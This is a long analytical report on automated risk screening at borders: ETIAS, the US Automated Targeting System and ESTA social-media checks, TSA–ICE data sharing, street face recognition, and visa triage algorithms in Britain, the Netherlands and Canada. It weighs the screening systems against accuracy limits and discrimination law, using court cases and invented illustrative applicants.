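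The Central Unit at Frontex will also write the VIS indicators, but the VIS will have its own screening board and its own advisory board on fundamental rights. The statistics will come from the EES and the VIS, so missing exits and past refusals can distort these indicators in the same way.

A flag will have a different effect in visa cases. ETIAS automatically approves applicants with no hits, so a flag determines whether an official looks at the file at all. Consular staff examine visa applications anyway, so a flag will be one more item in a file that may already contain bank statements and an employer's letter, and it may influence how they read the rest. Visa applicants also have more to lose, because they tend to come from poorer countries and already face refusal far more often.

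Statewatch says the two laws share the same ban on sensitive traits, but the wording it quotes differs slightly from Article 33. Article 33 bans the use of race and similar information absolutely, in a separate sentence. In Statewatch's quotation, the word "solely" comes before the whole list, so a government could argue that race may be one factor among several. If the VIS law uses that wording, the courts should read it in the stricter sense, because the looser reading would allow explicit racial profiling whenever officials combined race with another factor, such as an age range.

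### Why nobody can apply yet

In March 2025 EU home affairs ministers endorsed a timetable that put the start of ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026, according to EU Reporter's *Revised timeline for the EES and ETIAS* (2025). eu-LISA's *EES-ETIAS Advisory Group reviews progress* shows that the target was still the end of 2026 in December 2025. The EES then had problems. On 17 June 2026 eu-LISA's management board discussed the launch, and VisasNews, citing the Financial Times, reported that the agency no longer thought a 2026 start was realistic.

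By July, *EU delays ETIAS 'visa' system, again* (Klurman, 2026) was reporting a delay until 2027, with no specific date. *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributed the August postponement to technical failures in the EES. The official ETIAS website has since removed the 2026 target from its banner, according to the immigration firm Newland Chase.

ETIAS faces other obstacles besides the EES. In a progress report published in March 2026, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the system's data protection impact assessment and other privacy documents would not be ready. It also complained of legal uncertainty because the Commission had not issued guidance due in 2024. Statewatch, which describes the report, asked the Commission about the delay and got no reply. A Belgian human rights group's challenge to the ETIAS rules has also reached the EU Court of Justice.

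eu-LISA's board was due to meet again in Dublin from 17 to 19 November 2026. No new launch date appears to have come out of that meeting, and the board could not have set one itself, since the decision belongs to the Commission. A start in 2027 is therefore an expectation without an official date behind it.

Border guards will not immediately turn people away for lacking an authorisation when ETIAS launches. Immigrazione.it (2025) describes a transitional period of at least six months in which travellers should apply but can still enter without an authorisation if they meet the other conditions. A grace period of at least six more months will then exempt travellers entering for the first time since the transition ended. If ETIAS started on 1 July 2027, such a traveller could arrive without an authorisation until at least the end of June 2028.

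## How does the United States score travellers, and how far inland does the screening reach?

ETIAS has no launch date, but the United States has screened travellers in much the same way for about two decades. If Anna Novak books a flight from Manchester to New York, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) will compare her ESTA application and airline booking with government databases and rules about suspicious travel. CBP does this through the Automated Targeting System, which it also uses to check cargo, visa applicants and returning American citizens.

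### What the Automated Targeting System does

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, describes the system's data sources in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), which it extended over the following years. The system holds the official copy of PNR and copies data from more than 20 other systems. For Anna, the copied data include her ESTA answers, the passport details the airline sends and any earlier entries to the United States. For other people, they include student records, refused visas and immigration arrests. Officers can also use the system to search Interpol's records and the files of commercial data brokers.

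The software first checks Anna against lists such as the terrorist watchlist and outstanding arrest warrants. It then compares her data with targeting rules, which CBP bases on officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. Some rules are uniform, and users can define others for a local operation. An invented rule, for example, might flag a passenger who buys a one-way ticket two days before departure and connects through a city that drug couriers use. If Anna's booking meets every condition of the rule, the system produces a hit, and an officer must confirm that she is still of interest.

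The officer sees a single profile that merges records from many systems. This saves logging in to each one, but the software must match the records to the right person. If it adds a customs offence by a different Anna Novak to the traveller's profile, the officer may think the traveller committed it. DHS admits that the copied data may be out of date or wrong and that it cannot fully remove this risk.

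Since 2019 DHS has also described a face search that starts up to 24 hours before departure. CBP collects photographs of listed passengers from passports, visas and earlier encounters, then compares them with those of people wanted or under suspicion. This can catch someone travelling under a new name. It may not work on Anna's first trip, because CBP may not have a picture of her. Like any search of a long watchlist, it can also produce false matches, and DHS requires staff to review each match by hand.

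After a confirmed hit, CBP can refuse Anna's ESTA, advise the airline not to let her board because officers would probably turn her away, or send her to a second inspection when she lands. DHS states that CBP will not refuse entry or recommend against boarding based on face recognition alone.

The system keeps its own records for up to 15 years. During the 2017 assessment, CBP discovered that the system was also keeping copied records for 15 years, even when the source system had to delete them sooner. CBP had probably shared some of these copies with other agencies. DHS defends long retention by arguing that a terrorist may visit several times before an attack, so a pattern may take years to appear. That is a reason to keep some travel histories, but it doesn't explain why the system should keep copies after the originals have to be deleted.

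### Is there a score?

According to DHS, CBP checks whether each traveller matches a rule but does not give travellers scores. It does score cargo. The system adds up the weights of the rules each shipment matches, and in some places it automatically holds a shipment whose total exceeds a threshold.

The belief that travellers get scores dates from 2006, when a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) notice described risk assessments of travellers that the department might keep for 40 years. Newspapers reported the assessments as scores. DHS cut the retention period to 15 years in 2007. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, does rate some of the people it monitors, using a model called the Hurricane Score.

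A system without scores can still sort people by risk. It may give an officer less information than a score would, because a match does not show whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 people who match the rule turn out to be smugglers. CBP could calculate that rate from its own inspections.

Anna can ask for a copy of her PNR, but DHS generally withholds the targeting rules, her results under them and any reports that analysts have written about her. Outsiders therefore know what kind of data the rules use and what can happen after a hit, but not which traits a rule combines or how often it is right. They also cannot check the department's claim that travellers get no score.

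### ESTA and five years of social media

Anna pays $40.62 to apply for an ESTA. She enters her passport and contact details, her job, and any criminal record or past visa refusals, but can leave the social media question blank. If CBP refuses her application, she can apply for a visa at a consulate.

In December 2025 CBP announced that the social media question would become compulsory and cover the past five years. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP requests comments on revisions of Form I-94 and ESTA application* lists other planned changes, including a selfie, IP addresses, hidden data from uploaded photographs and a move from the website to a phone app. Van der Velde (2026), in *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*, quotes plans to add phone numbers from the last five years, email addresses from the last ten and details of family members "when feasible". The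 quoted plans also include fingerprints, iris scans and DNA.

None of this is in force. Cozen O'Connor's *CBP Proposes Broader ESTA Data Collection* (2025) explains that CBP published the plan as a request to collect information rather than a proposed rule. That process normally requires two public notices before the White House budget office approves a changed form. Van der Velde searched the official records on 3 December 2026 and found no second notice. CBP's guidance, last modified on 23 November, still described the question as optional.

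An earlier attempt to make the question compulsory got further but failed. CBP proposed the change in November 2021 and published the second notice in February 2022. In May 2023 the budget office recorded that CBP had made the question optional again after the office's review.

CBP may also scale back the plan. At a travel conference in May 2026, CBP official Matt Davies described a "waterfall" version in which the amount applicants had to disclose would depend on their other answers. According to AltexSoft's *US May Soften ESTA Social Checks as Tourism Pushback Grows*, CBP has not explained the criteria because it considers some of them sensitive for law enforcement. This version would spare most visitors the extra questions, but anyone who got them could guess that an earlier answer had triggered them. Someone with bad intentions could then try different answers until the extra questions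 stopped appearing, unless CBP kept track of abandoned forms.

CBP says that social media names help it confirm who an applicant is and find links to security threats. It is also carrying out a January 2025 executive order, quoted in AIP's *Policy Primer* (2026), that calls for foreigners to be "vetted and screened to the maximum degree possible". An account with ten years of posts from Manchester would be some evidence that Anna is who she claims to be. But a terrorist can leave out an incriminating account or create a harmless one, and CBP would have to find the hidden account by other means. Honest people may have more trouble. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Plans Notable Changes to Visa Vetting* (2025) notes that the proposal leaves open how applicants should report inactive or private accounts, and what happens if they have deleted old posts. Anna may appear to have lied if she forgets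 an account she opened in 2022.

The travel industry objects to the cost. The World Travel & Tourism Council estimated that the plan could reduce visitor spending in 2026 by up to $15.7 billion in its high-impact scenario. It based the figure on a survey of 4,563 travellers, and respondents who said they would stay away may still come.

### Visa applicants must open their profiles

Visa applicants have had to list their social media usernames since 2019. In 2025 the State Department, which issues visas, began telling students and then other groups to make their profiles public. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) reports that since 1 October the instruction has also covered foreign journalists, and Canadian and Mexican professionals who work in the United States under a trade agreement. The instruction already applied to skilled workers on H-1B visas, exchange visitors,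 religious workers and fiancés of American citizens.

A profile set to "public" is visible to everyone, including the applicant's own government. A journalist may expose a source who once commented on her photographs, and a student from an authoritarian country may expose relatives there. The State Department could prevent much of this exposure by letting applicants share their profiles only with a consular account.

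The free-speech objection is that people will delete posts or stop writing them if officials may hold the posts against them. Morrow (2026), in *The Government’s Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements*, argues that such requirements affect basic First Amendment rights and that the public has a right to know why the government introduced them. The government treats each visa decision as a matter of national security and maintains that nobody abroad has a right to a visa.

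Courts have given the government wide discretion over this screening. Two documentary film organisations challenged the 2019 requirement, arguing that it deterred foreign film-makers from speaking freely online. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case, deferring to the executive on whom to admit. The organisations appealed.

### Checks that continue after the visa

In August 2025 the State Department said it was reviewing all of the more than 55 million people who held valid US visas. It described this as continuous vetting, in which new information about an overstay, a crime or support for terrorism can lead it to revoke a visa at any time. A consulate's approval is therefore provisional. This is useful when, for example, somebody commits a serious crime a year after getting a ten-year visa.

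A court hearing in April 2025 showed in unusual detail how such a check can go wrong. ICE had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and got roughly 6,400 hits. It then ended thousands of students' records in SEVIS, the database that schools and officials use to track whether a student has lawful status. One of those students, Akshar Patel, had been charged with reckless driving but not convicted. Students sued across the country, many judges ordered ICE to restore their records, and ICE reversed the policy within weeks.

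The database may have correctly recorded that Patel had faced a charge, but it was a mistake to treat that as a reason to end his status. A better matching algorithm would not have prevented this mistake, though an official who read past the first line of his file might have.

Visa revocations based on speech are harder to trace to software. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to search foreign students' posts for support for Hamas. Later that month immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, after the department revoked her visa. She had co-written an opinion piece in the student newspaper that criticised the university's response to the war in Gaza.

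University teachers' associations sued over the policy, and the case went to trial in Boston in July 2025. A senior ICE official testified that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous private website that profiles critics of Israel. The trial evidence neither rules out the AI programme that Axios reported nor establishes that an algorithm picked out Öztürk.

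In September 2025 the judge, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. He held that foreigners lawfully in the United States have the same freedom of speech as citizens. Foreign professors had testified that they stopped publishing, travelling or attending protests, which gave the court evidence that the policy was silencing people. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, but this one suggests that the same post may have much stronger protection once its writer is inside the country.

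### From airport security to deportation

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security checks, also screens passengers on domestic flights. Its Secure Flight programme, created in 2007 as a counter-terrorism measure, compares their names with watchlists. If Anna flew from New York to Boston, she would be screened without crossing a border.

ICE now uses that information to find people it wants to deport. Reuters' *ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from US airport security* (2026) drew on internal ICE data from January 2025 to February 2026. The TSA supplied records on more than 31,000 travellers, and ICE arrested more than 800 people after these tips, or about 1 for every 39 records. This ratio does not measure accuracy, because ICE may have correctly identified someone but had no officer free to go to the airport. Reuters could not establish how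 many of the arrests took place in airports.

In March 2026, the TSA told ICE that a mother and daughter with a removal order planned to fly from San Francisco. ICE found them at the airport and deported them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a New York Times report. DHS defended the arrest by citing the removal order, so the tip was accurate by the government's account. The dispute is about whether airport security should provide it.

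The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) obtained the May 2025 agreement between the TSA and ICE through a lawsuit. It provides for the TSA to share data with ICE and for ICE to store the data in its own repository. The agencies blacked out almost all of the appendices that specify which data. Acting TSA head Ha Nguyen McNeill had told Congress under oath that the TSA does not "send the information to ICE" and only helps ICE check against it. The agreement alone does not prove that the TSA shared any data, but ICE's own count of 31,000 records makes McNeill's testimony very hard to defend.

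Mayer Brown's *Increased ICE Enforcement at US Airports Targeting Domestic Air Travelers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, reports that the data sharing used to focus on people with final removal orders but has since expanded beyond them. According to *Rep. Tlaib introduces bill to stop data sharing between TSA and ICE* (Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib, 2026), ICE is targeting people who are waiting for visa extensions or have recently married US citizens. The blacked-out appendices make it hard to check whether the agencies select such people deliberately. The arrests continued into late November, when *ICE airport arrests spark outrage during busy holiday travel week* (Tubman, 2026) described agents detaining travellers at the gate.

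### A border check on the pavement

ICE and CBP officers also carry a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on their phones. They can photograph someone in the street and search several government databases for the face. DHS lists the app in its public inventory of AI tools. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe its use in Minnesota during an operation in early 2026 that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. They argue that it exposes both citizens and immigrants to surveillance and that Black migrants suffer most. The use of the app is well documented. The racial effect is plausible, given the gaps in false match rates that NIST found, but to show it, researchers would need to know how many people officers scanned and how many matches were wrong.

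The technology news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that the app could search about 200 million images. Even at a false match rate of one in a billion, someone who was not in a database that size would have about an 18% chance of matching a stranger. Poor street photographs make errors more likely. In an Oregon court case, an immigration officer testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman.

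How officers use a match matters even more. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had called a face match a "definitive" finding of someone's status, which an officer could trust over a birth certificate. If that is correct, an American stopped in Minneapolis has less protection from a false match than Anna does at the New York airport, where CBP's policy forbids refusing her on a face match alone.

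A recent ruling suggests that arresting someone on a face match alone would be unlawful. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November a federal judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case involved a local detective and has not yet gone to trial, but the constitutional limits on arrest apply to immigration officers too. The ruling could matter more if ICE gives its facial recognition tool to thousands of local police officers, a plan described in Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

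### Street records that return to the border

An encounter in the street can also affect a later trip. Nicole Cleland, an American citizen from Minnesota, said in a court declaration that she was observing immigration agents in January 2026 when one addressed her by name and told her he had used face recognition. Three days later CBP revoked her membership of Global Entry, a scheme that gives pre-approved travellers a faster border check.

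Cleland infers that the agent's record of her caused the revocation. The timing supports her inference but does not prove it. The necessary links between databases exist. DHS lists ICE's arrest and immigration enforcement records among the data that the Automated Targeting System copies, and CBP uses the system to vet members of trusted traveller schemes.

*ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes a similar route. Court records from another lawsuit, in Maine, show how ICE's data on the subjects of its cases can reach CBP's screening. The data-analysis company Palantir supplies ICE's case management software. If an agent enters a protester as the subject of a case, an officer at an airport might later see the entry without knowing how little basis it had. The records do not establish how often observers or protesters have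 been stopped at the border as a result.

### Drivers who never approached the border

The Border Patrol, the part of CBP that polices the land between official crossings, applies similar methods to cars. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Associated Press, 2025, published by PBS) describes a programme that monitors millions of drivers. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents sometimes hid the cameras in ordinary traffic equipment, and local police stopped some of the drivers. The report draws on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of court and government documents.

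In September 2026 404 Media published an internal document from this work. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Olson, who works on a licensed cannabis farm in California. One night in May he was driving home to Wisconsin on Interstate 90, most of whose Montana stretch is well over 100 miles from the Canadian border. A state trooper stopped him and said his number plate was partly hidden.

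After prosecutors charged Olson, his defence received a DHS document by Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol agent on a Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team in Spokane, Washington. Phelps wrote that restricted databases had suggested "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". In his own report, quoted in *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026), the trooper confirmed that Phelps had told him about a vehicle with signs of possible drug trafficking. Cox found another such team in Laredo, Texas.

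These papers prove that a federal analyst used financial data to pick out a driver and that the trooper gave the driver a different reason for the stop. They don't identify the databases or show whether software or Phelps himself noticed the pattern. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) describes the government feeding bank records in bulk to an algorithm, which may be happening, but Phelps's document does not show it.

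*CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), criticises CBP for refusing to disclose how it got the data. One possible source appears in the contents list of the DHS assessment, which has an entry on Bank Secrecy Act data from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Banks must send FinCEN reports of large cash transactions and of activity they find suspicious. If Phelps used those reports, he saw much less than Olson's full bank records, though Olson would still have had no idea that such a report could lead to a traffic stop. The list also includes commercial number plate data.

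CBP told 404 Media that its analysis helps identify threats and follows the law and privacy rules, and that revealing its methods could endanger agents and investigations. Olson's case partly supports the agency, because he was carrying cannabis products and authorities later charged him with intent to distribute. But one stop that found drugs doesn't show how many others found nothing. Drivers whom police search and release usually face no criminal case, so they don't receive a document like the one Olson's defence obtained.

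## Does sorting visa applicants by risk discriminate?

CBP keeps its targeting rules secret, so outsiders cannot test whether the rules discriminate. Lawsuits, leaks and official publications have revealed more about how Britain, the Netherlands and Canada sort visa applications. All three have used triage, so some applicants get a quick decision while others wait longer and answer more questions. Critics have accused all three governments of racial discrimination, and each has replied that officers make the decisions.

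### Britain's traffic lights

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applicants green, yellow or red (EPIC, *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm*, 2020). The tool used nationality as one of its inputs, and applicants with riskier ratings faced more scrutiny. The Home Office never published the full algorithm. The government's independent inspector of borders described the tool in 2017 and warned that it could end up making the decisions in practice, although Palmiotto writes in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) that the practice remained unknown until 2020.

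In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. Foxglove, a non-profit that brings cases about technology, represented JCWI. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI argued that the tool discriminated by race, because the Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race. It also argued that the tool was irrational, because refusals kept a nationality on a list of suspect nationalities, and being on the list led to more refusals.

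An invented example shows how such a loop could work. Suppose the Home Office lists a nationality for close checks whenever officers refuse more than 15% of its applicants. Countries A and B send identical applicants. Officers refuse 10% of them after an ordinary check and 20% after a close one, because they find more gaps in a file the longer they look. One year a gang selling forged letters pushes A's refusal rate to 16%, so A goes on the list. After the police arrest the gang, A stays on the list because close checks alone keep its refusal rate at 20%, while B stays off it with a rate of 10%.

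The Home Office defended the tool by saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In the example, too, nobody decides a case by its rating, yet A's applicants still face twice as many refusals. The defence would have been stronger if the Home Office had shown that officials compared refusal rates under equal scrutiny before they listed a country.

The Home Office withdrew the tool before any court considered these arguments, so the challenge set no precedent and the department never had to reveal its list. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), government lawyers wrote to Foxglove on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and it did so four days later. The department still rejected JCWI's allegations in a statement reported in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa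 algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

The Home Office promised to redesign its streaming tool by 30 October and to assess the effects on equality and data protection (Computer Weekly, 2020). In the meantime, staff sorted applications by personal history, such as previous travel, without considering nationality. The Home Office later introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution, which sends applications to caseworkers based on how complex they appear. Devine (2025), in *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*, found little public sign that AI decides British visa applications. However, software carries out most first-line checks for the ETA, Britain's travel authorisation, and lawyers described clients who were turned down because of old visa refusals that should not have mattered. A visa refusal from when the streaming tool was in use could therefore still count against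 someone.

### The Dutch profiles

The Dutch foreign ministry still uses its system, Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (IOB), or "information-supported decision-making". The ministry explains how it works in *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (2023).

Bikash Thapa, an invented applicant, is an unmarried 37-year-old electrician from Kathmandu who wants to spend a week in Amsterdam. The software first looks for records about him, his sponsor or his employer in the ministry's own files and in data from the immigration service, the border police and other agencies. An earlier overstay or a forged document would produce a hit. The software then compares his form with profiles of past applicants. A profile can use seven characteristics:

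- nationality
- sex
- age group
- marital status
- occupation
- main purpose of the trip
- place of application

Each profile must combine at least three characteristics, including both personal details and details of the application. A profile can therefore combine sex, nationality and purpose of travel, but not just sex, age and nationality, because all three are personal details.

Officials wrote the if-then rules that determine when a group's record justifies a profile. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Podt (beiden D66)* (2023), a set of written questions from the lower house of parliament, then foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra said the software produces about 1,100 profiles a month. Most are favourable and speed applications up. The software adds up Bikash's hits to get a score and recommends a fast, regular or intensive track. Records about him count for more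 in the score than any profile. He might have an extra interview on the intensive track. The officer still decides, and can refuse him only on grounds listed in the EU Visa Code, which do not include the track.

In April 2023 the newspaper NRC and the journalism collective Lighthouse Reports revealed internal documents about the system. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling*, one risk profile covered Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, and another covered unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 who wanted a tourist visa. Bikash fits the second profile. The ministry's data protection officer had been warning the ministry since at least 2021 and had advised it to "immediately stop" profiling applicants partly by nationality and treating them unequally as a result. In March 2023 officers were refusing 33% of applications on the intensive track, compared with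 3.5% on the low-risk track. This gap could exist because the profiles pick out weak applications or because the label makes officers suspicious.

Hoekstra told parliament that the algorithm did not discriminate. He cited outside advice, including a second opinion from the consultancy Privacy Management Partners and a memo from the state's lawyers. The memo, Kantoor Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP* (2023), responded to the data protection officer's objection that nationality should count as indirectly sensitive data. But Privacy Management Partners had written that it could not tell whether the algorithm was biased without a statistical test, and had approved the process only on condition that there was no bias. In May the Dutch data protection authority summoned Hoekstra to explain the system in person, according to DutchNews'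 *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023).

The ministry commissioned two statistical tests. It rejected the first, by a government IT team, partly because the team had treated the intensive track as a prediction of refusal. The second, by the Canadian company SigmaRed, is *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), which the next minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, summarised in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024). SigmaRed examined about 2.47 million applications and found no disproportionate treatment by age, sex or marital status. Yemeni was the only nationality that stood out, scoring 0.52 on a ratio that should lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The ministry explained this by pointing out that 2.02% of Yemenis later claimed asylum, about twelve times the 0.17% rate for everyone else, though about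 98% of Yemenis did not.

The test compares how often the profiles single out a nationality with how often officers refused that nationality in the past. If officers had unfairly refused half of all Surinamese applicants, profiles that reproduced that rate would have passed. SigmaRed's result suggests that the software follows past decisions closely, but it can't show whether those decisions were fair.

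Bruins Slot also argued that there was no feedback loop, because the refusal rate on the intensive track had fallen from almost 56% in 2017 to about 33%. This counts against a loop in which refusals keep rising, but it does not rule out the kind that affected country A, where the rate stays higher than it should be. The rate could also have fallen because the ministry started sending more blameless people to the intensive track.

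More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which 42 officers judged six invented applications with different track labels. The labels made no significant difference to their decisions. But if every officer judged all six, there were only about 84 decisions per label, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

*Information Supported Decision*, an entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register last changed in March 2025, lists the system (IOB) as in use, describes its impact as "minimal" and says that a human rights impact assessment will follow. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the House of Representatives in 2024 that IOB was a high-risk AI system, but the ministry's June 2025 inventory lists no high-risk AI, only one "impactful" algorithm. The classification matters because the EU's AI Act will impose its strictest duties on high-risk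 systems.

In August 2026 a Dutch judge criticised the ministry for not explaining its use of the algorithm, according to Drimble's *Rechters tikken overheid op de vingers over migratie-algoritmes* (2026). Serdouni's *Nederland weigert visum aan Marokkaanse, daarna duikt geheim algoritme op in haar dossier* reports that in 2023 the Netherlands refused a Moroccan woman a visa to visit her husband. She learned only during the court case that IOB had processed her application. On 16 September 2026 the Hague district court let the ministry keep the profiles secret from her and her lawyer, because future applicants might adapt their forms or try different consulates. The ministry says that she matched no profile. The judges, who have the profiles, must still check this and rule on the refusal.

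### Canada's model and its spreadsheet

Critics often confuse two tools used by Canada's immigration department, IRCC. One uses machine learning to triage visitor visa applications, and the other, Chinook, displays files to officers.

IRCC first tried the triage model in 2018 on online applications from China and India, and extended it to all visitor visa applications from abroad in January 2022. The model combines patterns learned from past decisions with rules written by experienced officers. For the most straightforward applications, the system approves eligibility, including whether the applicant is likely to leave on time, and an officer then checks for obstacles such as a criminal record. An officer decides both questions in all other cases. The system cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

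Under a 2019 directive, Canadian departments must publish an impact assessment before they automate decisions of this kind. A department answers a questionnaire, and its answers determine an impact level from one to four. IRCC's triage model was rated level two, "moderate". The questionnaire includes questions about the rights at stake and the safeguards in place, but it does not require a department to publish approval rates by nationality.

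Automating only approvals protects applicants from being refused by a machine, but it does not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose officers approved Nigerians less often than Chinese applicants with the same savings and travel history. A model trained on those decisions may send Nigerians to an officer more often, and the officer takes longer than the model and might refuse them.

IRCC staff built Chinook in Microsoft Excel in 2018 to pull information from the department's case system and show many applications as rows on one screen. It does not use machine learning. Officers can see warning words and risk indicators that colleagues have entered, and can pick standard wording for a refusal. Lawyers for refused applicants object that this encourages officers to skim files and give stock reasons. The department also did not keep officers' working spreadsheets, which makes it difficult to reconstruct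 how they reached a decision.

Refusal rates differ greatly by origin. In 2021 Canada refused 74% of French-speaking Africans who applied to study there and 59% of English-speaking Africans, the Canadian Press reported. That year a consultancy's report on racism inside IRCC recorded that staff called certain African countries "the dirty 30". The triage model cannot have caused the 2021 figures, because at the time it handled only visitor visa applications from China and India. Chinook might have contributed, but so might officers' prejudice or differences in applicants' finances.

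In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur who had been refused a work permit to start a lift business argued in the Federal Court that Chinook was unreliable. Justice Henry Brown upheld the refusal, reasoning that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to judge whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. Brown accepted that AI had assembled information for the officer, although Chinook is a spreadsheet tool, not AI. Under this approach, an applicant can still win if the officer ignored her evidence. But a judge who reads one file at a time will not discover that officers reject Senegalese students with the same bank balance they accept from French students.

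### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, such as race. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A visa office that interviewed every Black applicant would discriminate directly. If it required every applicant to have £5,000 in savings, it might discriminate indirectly, but it could defend the rule by showing that visitors need about that much money.

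In 2001 British immigration officers at Prague airport began questioning passengers before they boarded flights to Britain, to stop people who intended to claim asylum. They questioned Roma longer and more sceptically than other Czechs. In one set of figures, they had refused 68 of 78 Roma and 14 of 6,170 other passengers. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2004 that this was direct racial discrimination. Roma were more likely to claim asylum, but Baroness Hale explained that even a true generalisation about a racial group is not a lawful reason to treat one of its members worse.

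A proxy is permitted information that reveals a protected characteristic, such as race. Most people in Suriname descend from enslaved Africans or from Asian labourers, so a profile of Surinamese men in Paramaribo will hardly ever flag a white applicant. The planned ETIAS indicators raise the same problem when they use a traveller's city. If officials choose a proxy because of the race it stands for, that is direct discrimination. If they choose it for another reason, a court will usually treat the case as indirect discrimination and ask for a justification.

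### How far nationality may count

A visa office may be allowed to interview Nepalese applicants twice and everyone else once, although a British employer who did the same would break the law. Immigration control has to distinguish citizens from foreigners, and governments negotiate visa exemptions country by country. The EU's directive on racial equality therefore does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. The UN convention against racial discrimination forbids distinctions by "national origin", but in *Qatar v United Arab Emirates* (2021) the International Court of Justice held that this term does not include current nationality, reasoning that people can change their nationality but not their origin.

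Britain's Equality Act lets immigration officials discriminate by nationality or by ethnic or national origin, but only if immigration law requires or authorises it or a minister has personally authorised it. The exception does not cover colour or sex. JCWI's case would probably have depended on whether this exception covered the streaming tool, because rating people partly by nationality met the ordinary definition of direct discrimination.

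The Dutch ministry told the Tweede Kamer that, under a Hague appeal court ruling of 14 February 2023, distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if nationality is relevant to making the right visa decision. This is a fair argument, but the ministry left out the ruling's main result. Mpanzu Bamenga, a Black city councillor whom border police had picked out for a check at Eindhoven airport, had sued with several organisations, and the court forbade the border police to use ethnicity when selecting people for such checks.

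The UN committee that monitors the convention is stricter than the International Court. It considers a distinction between foreigners discriminatory unless it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. On either view, the Netherlands may require a visa from Bikash because he is Nepalese. It is much less clear that the country may treat him more strictly than a married Nepalese woman of the same age. To justify this, the ministry would have to show that unmarried Nepalese men in their late thirties cause a real problem, and that a milder method, such as checking Bikash's own travel history, would not work nearly as well.

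### Tendayi Achiume and the officers' hunches

Tendayi Achiume, the UN special rapporteur on racism from 2017 to 2022, argued in reports from 2020 and 2021 that digital borders reinforce racial discrimination. She said visa regimes already sort people by race, because the passports that allow visa-free entry to few countries belong mostly to people from Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Software trained on such a regime's records repeats this sorting and makes it look neutral. Achiume also argued that governments test new technology on migrants because migrants have few legal means to object. She stressed that discrimination does not require racist intent, and she called for a moratorium on border surveillance technology until governments adopt human rights safeguards.

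Her account explains how a system can follow every rule about nationality and still burden mainly people who are not white. It is less useful for judging whether a particular tool makes that burden worse, because most of it would apply equally to a consulate that uses paper files.

The Dutch ministry claims in its Algorithm Register entry that IOB makes the handling of applications more objective because it no longer depends only on one officer's judgment. Officers can discriminate without any software, as they did at Prague airport, and human judgment can be erratic. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared judges at the immigration court in Miami and found that one granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

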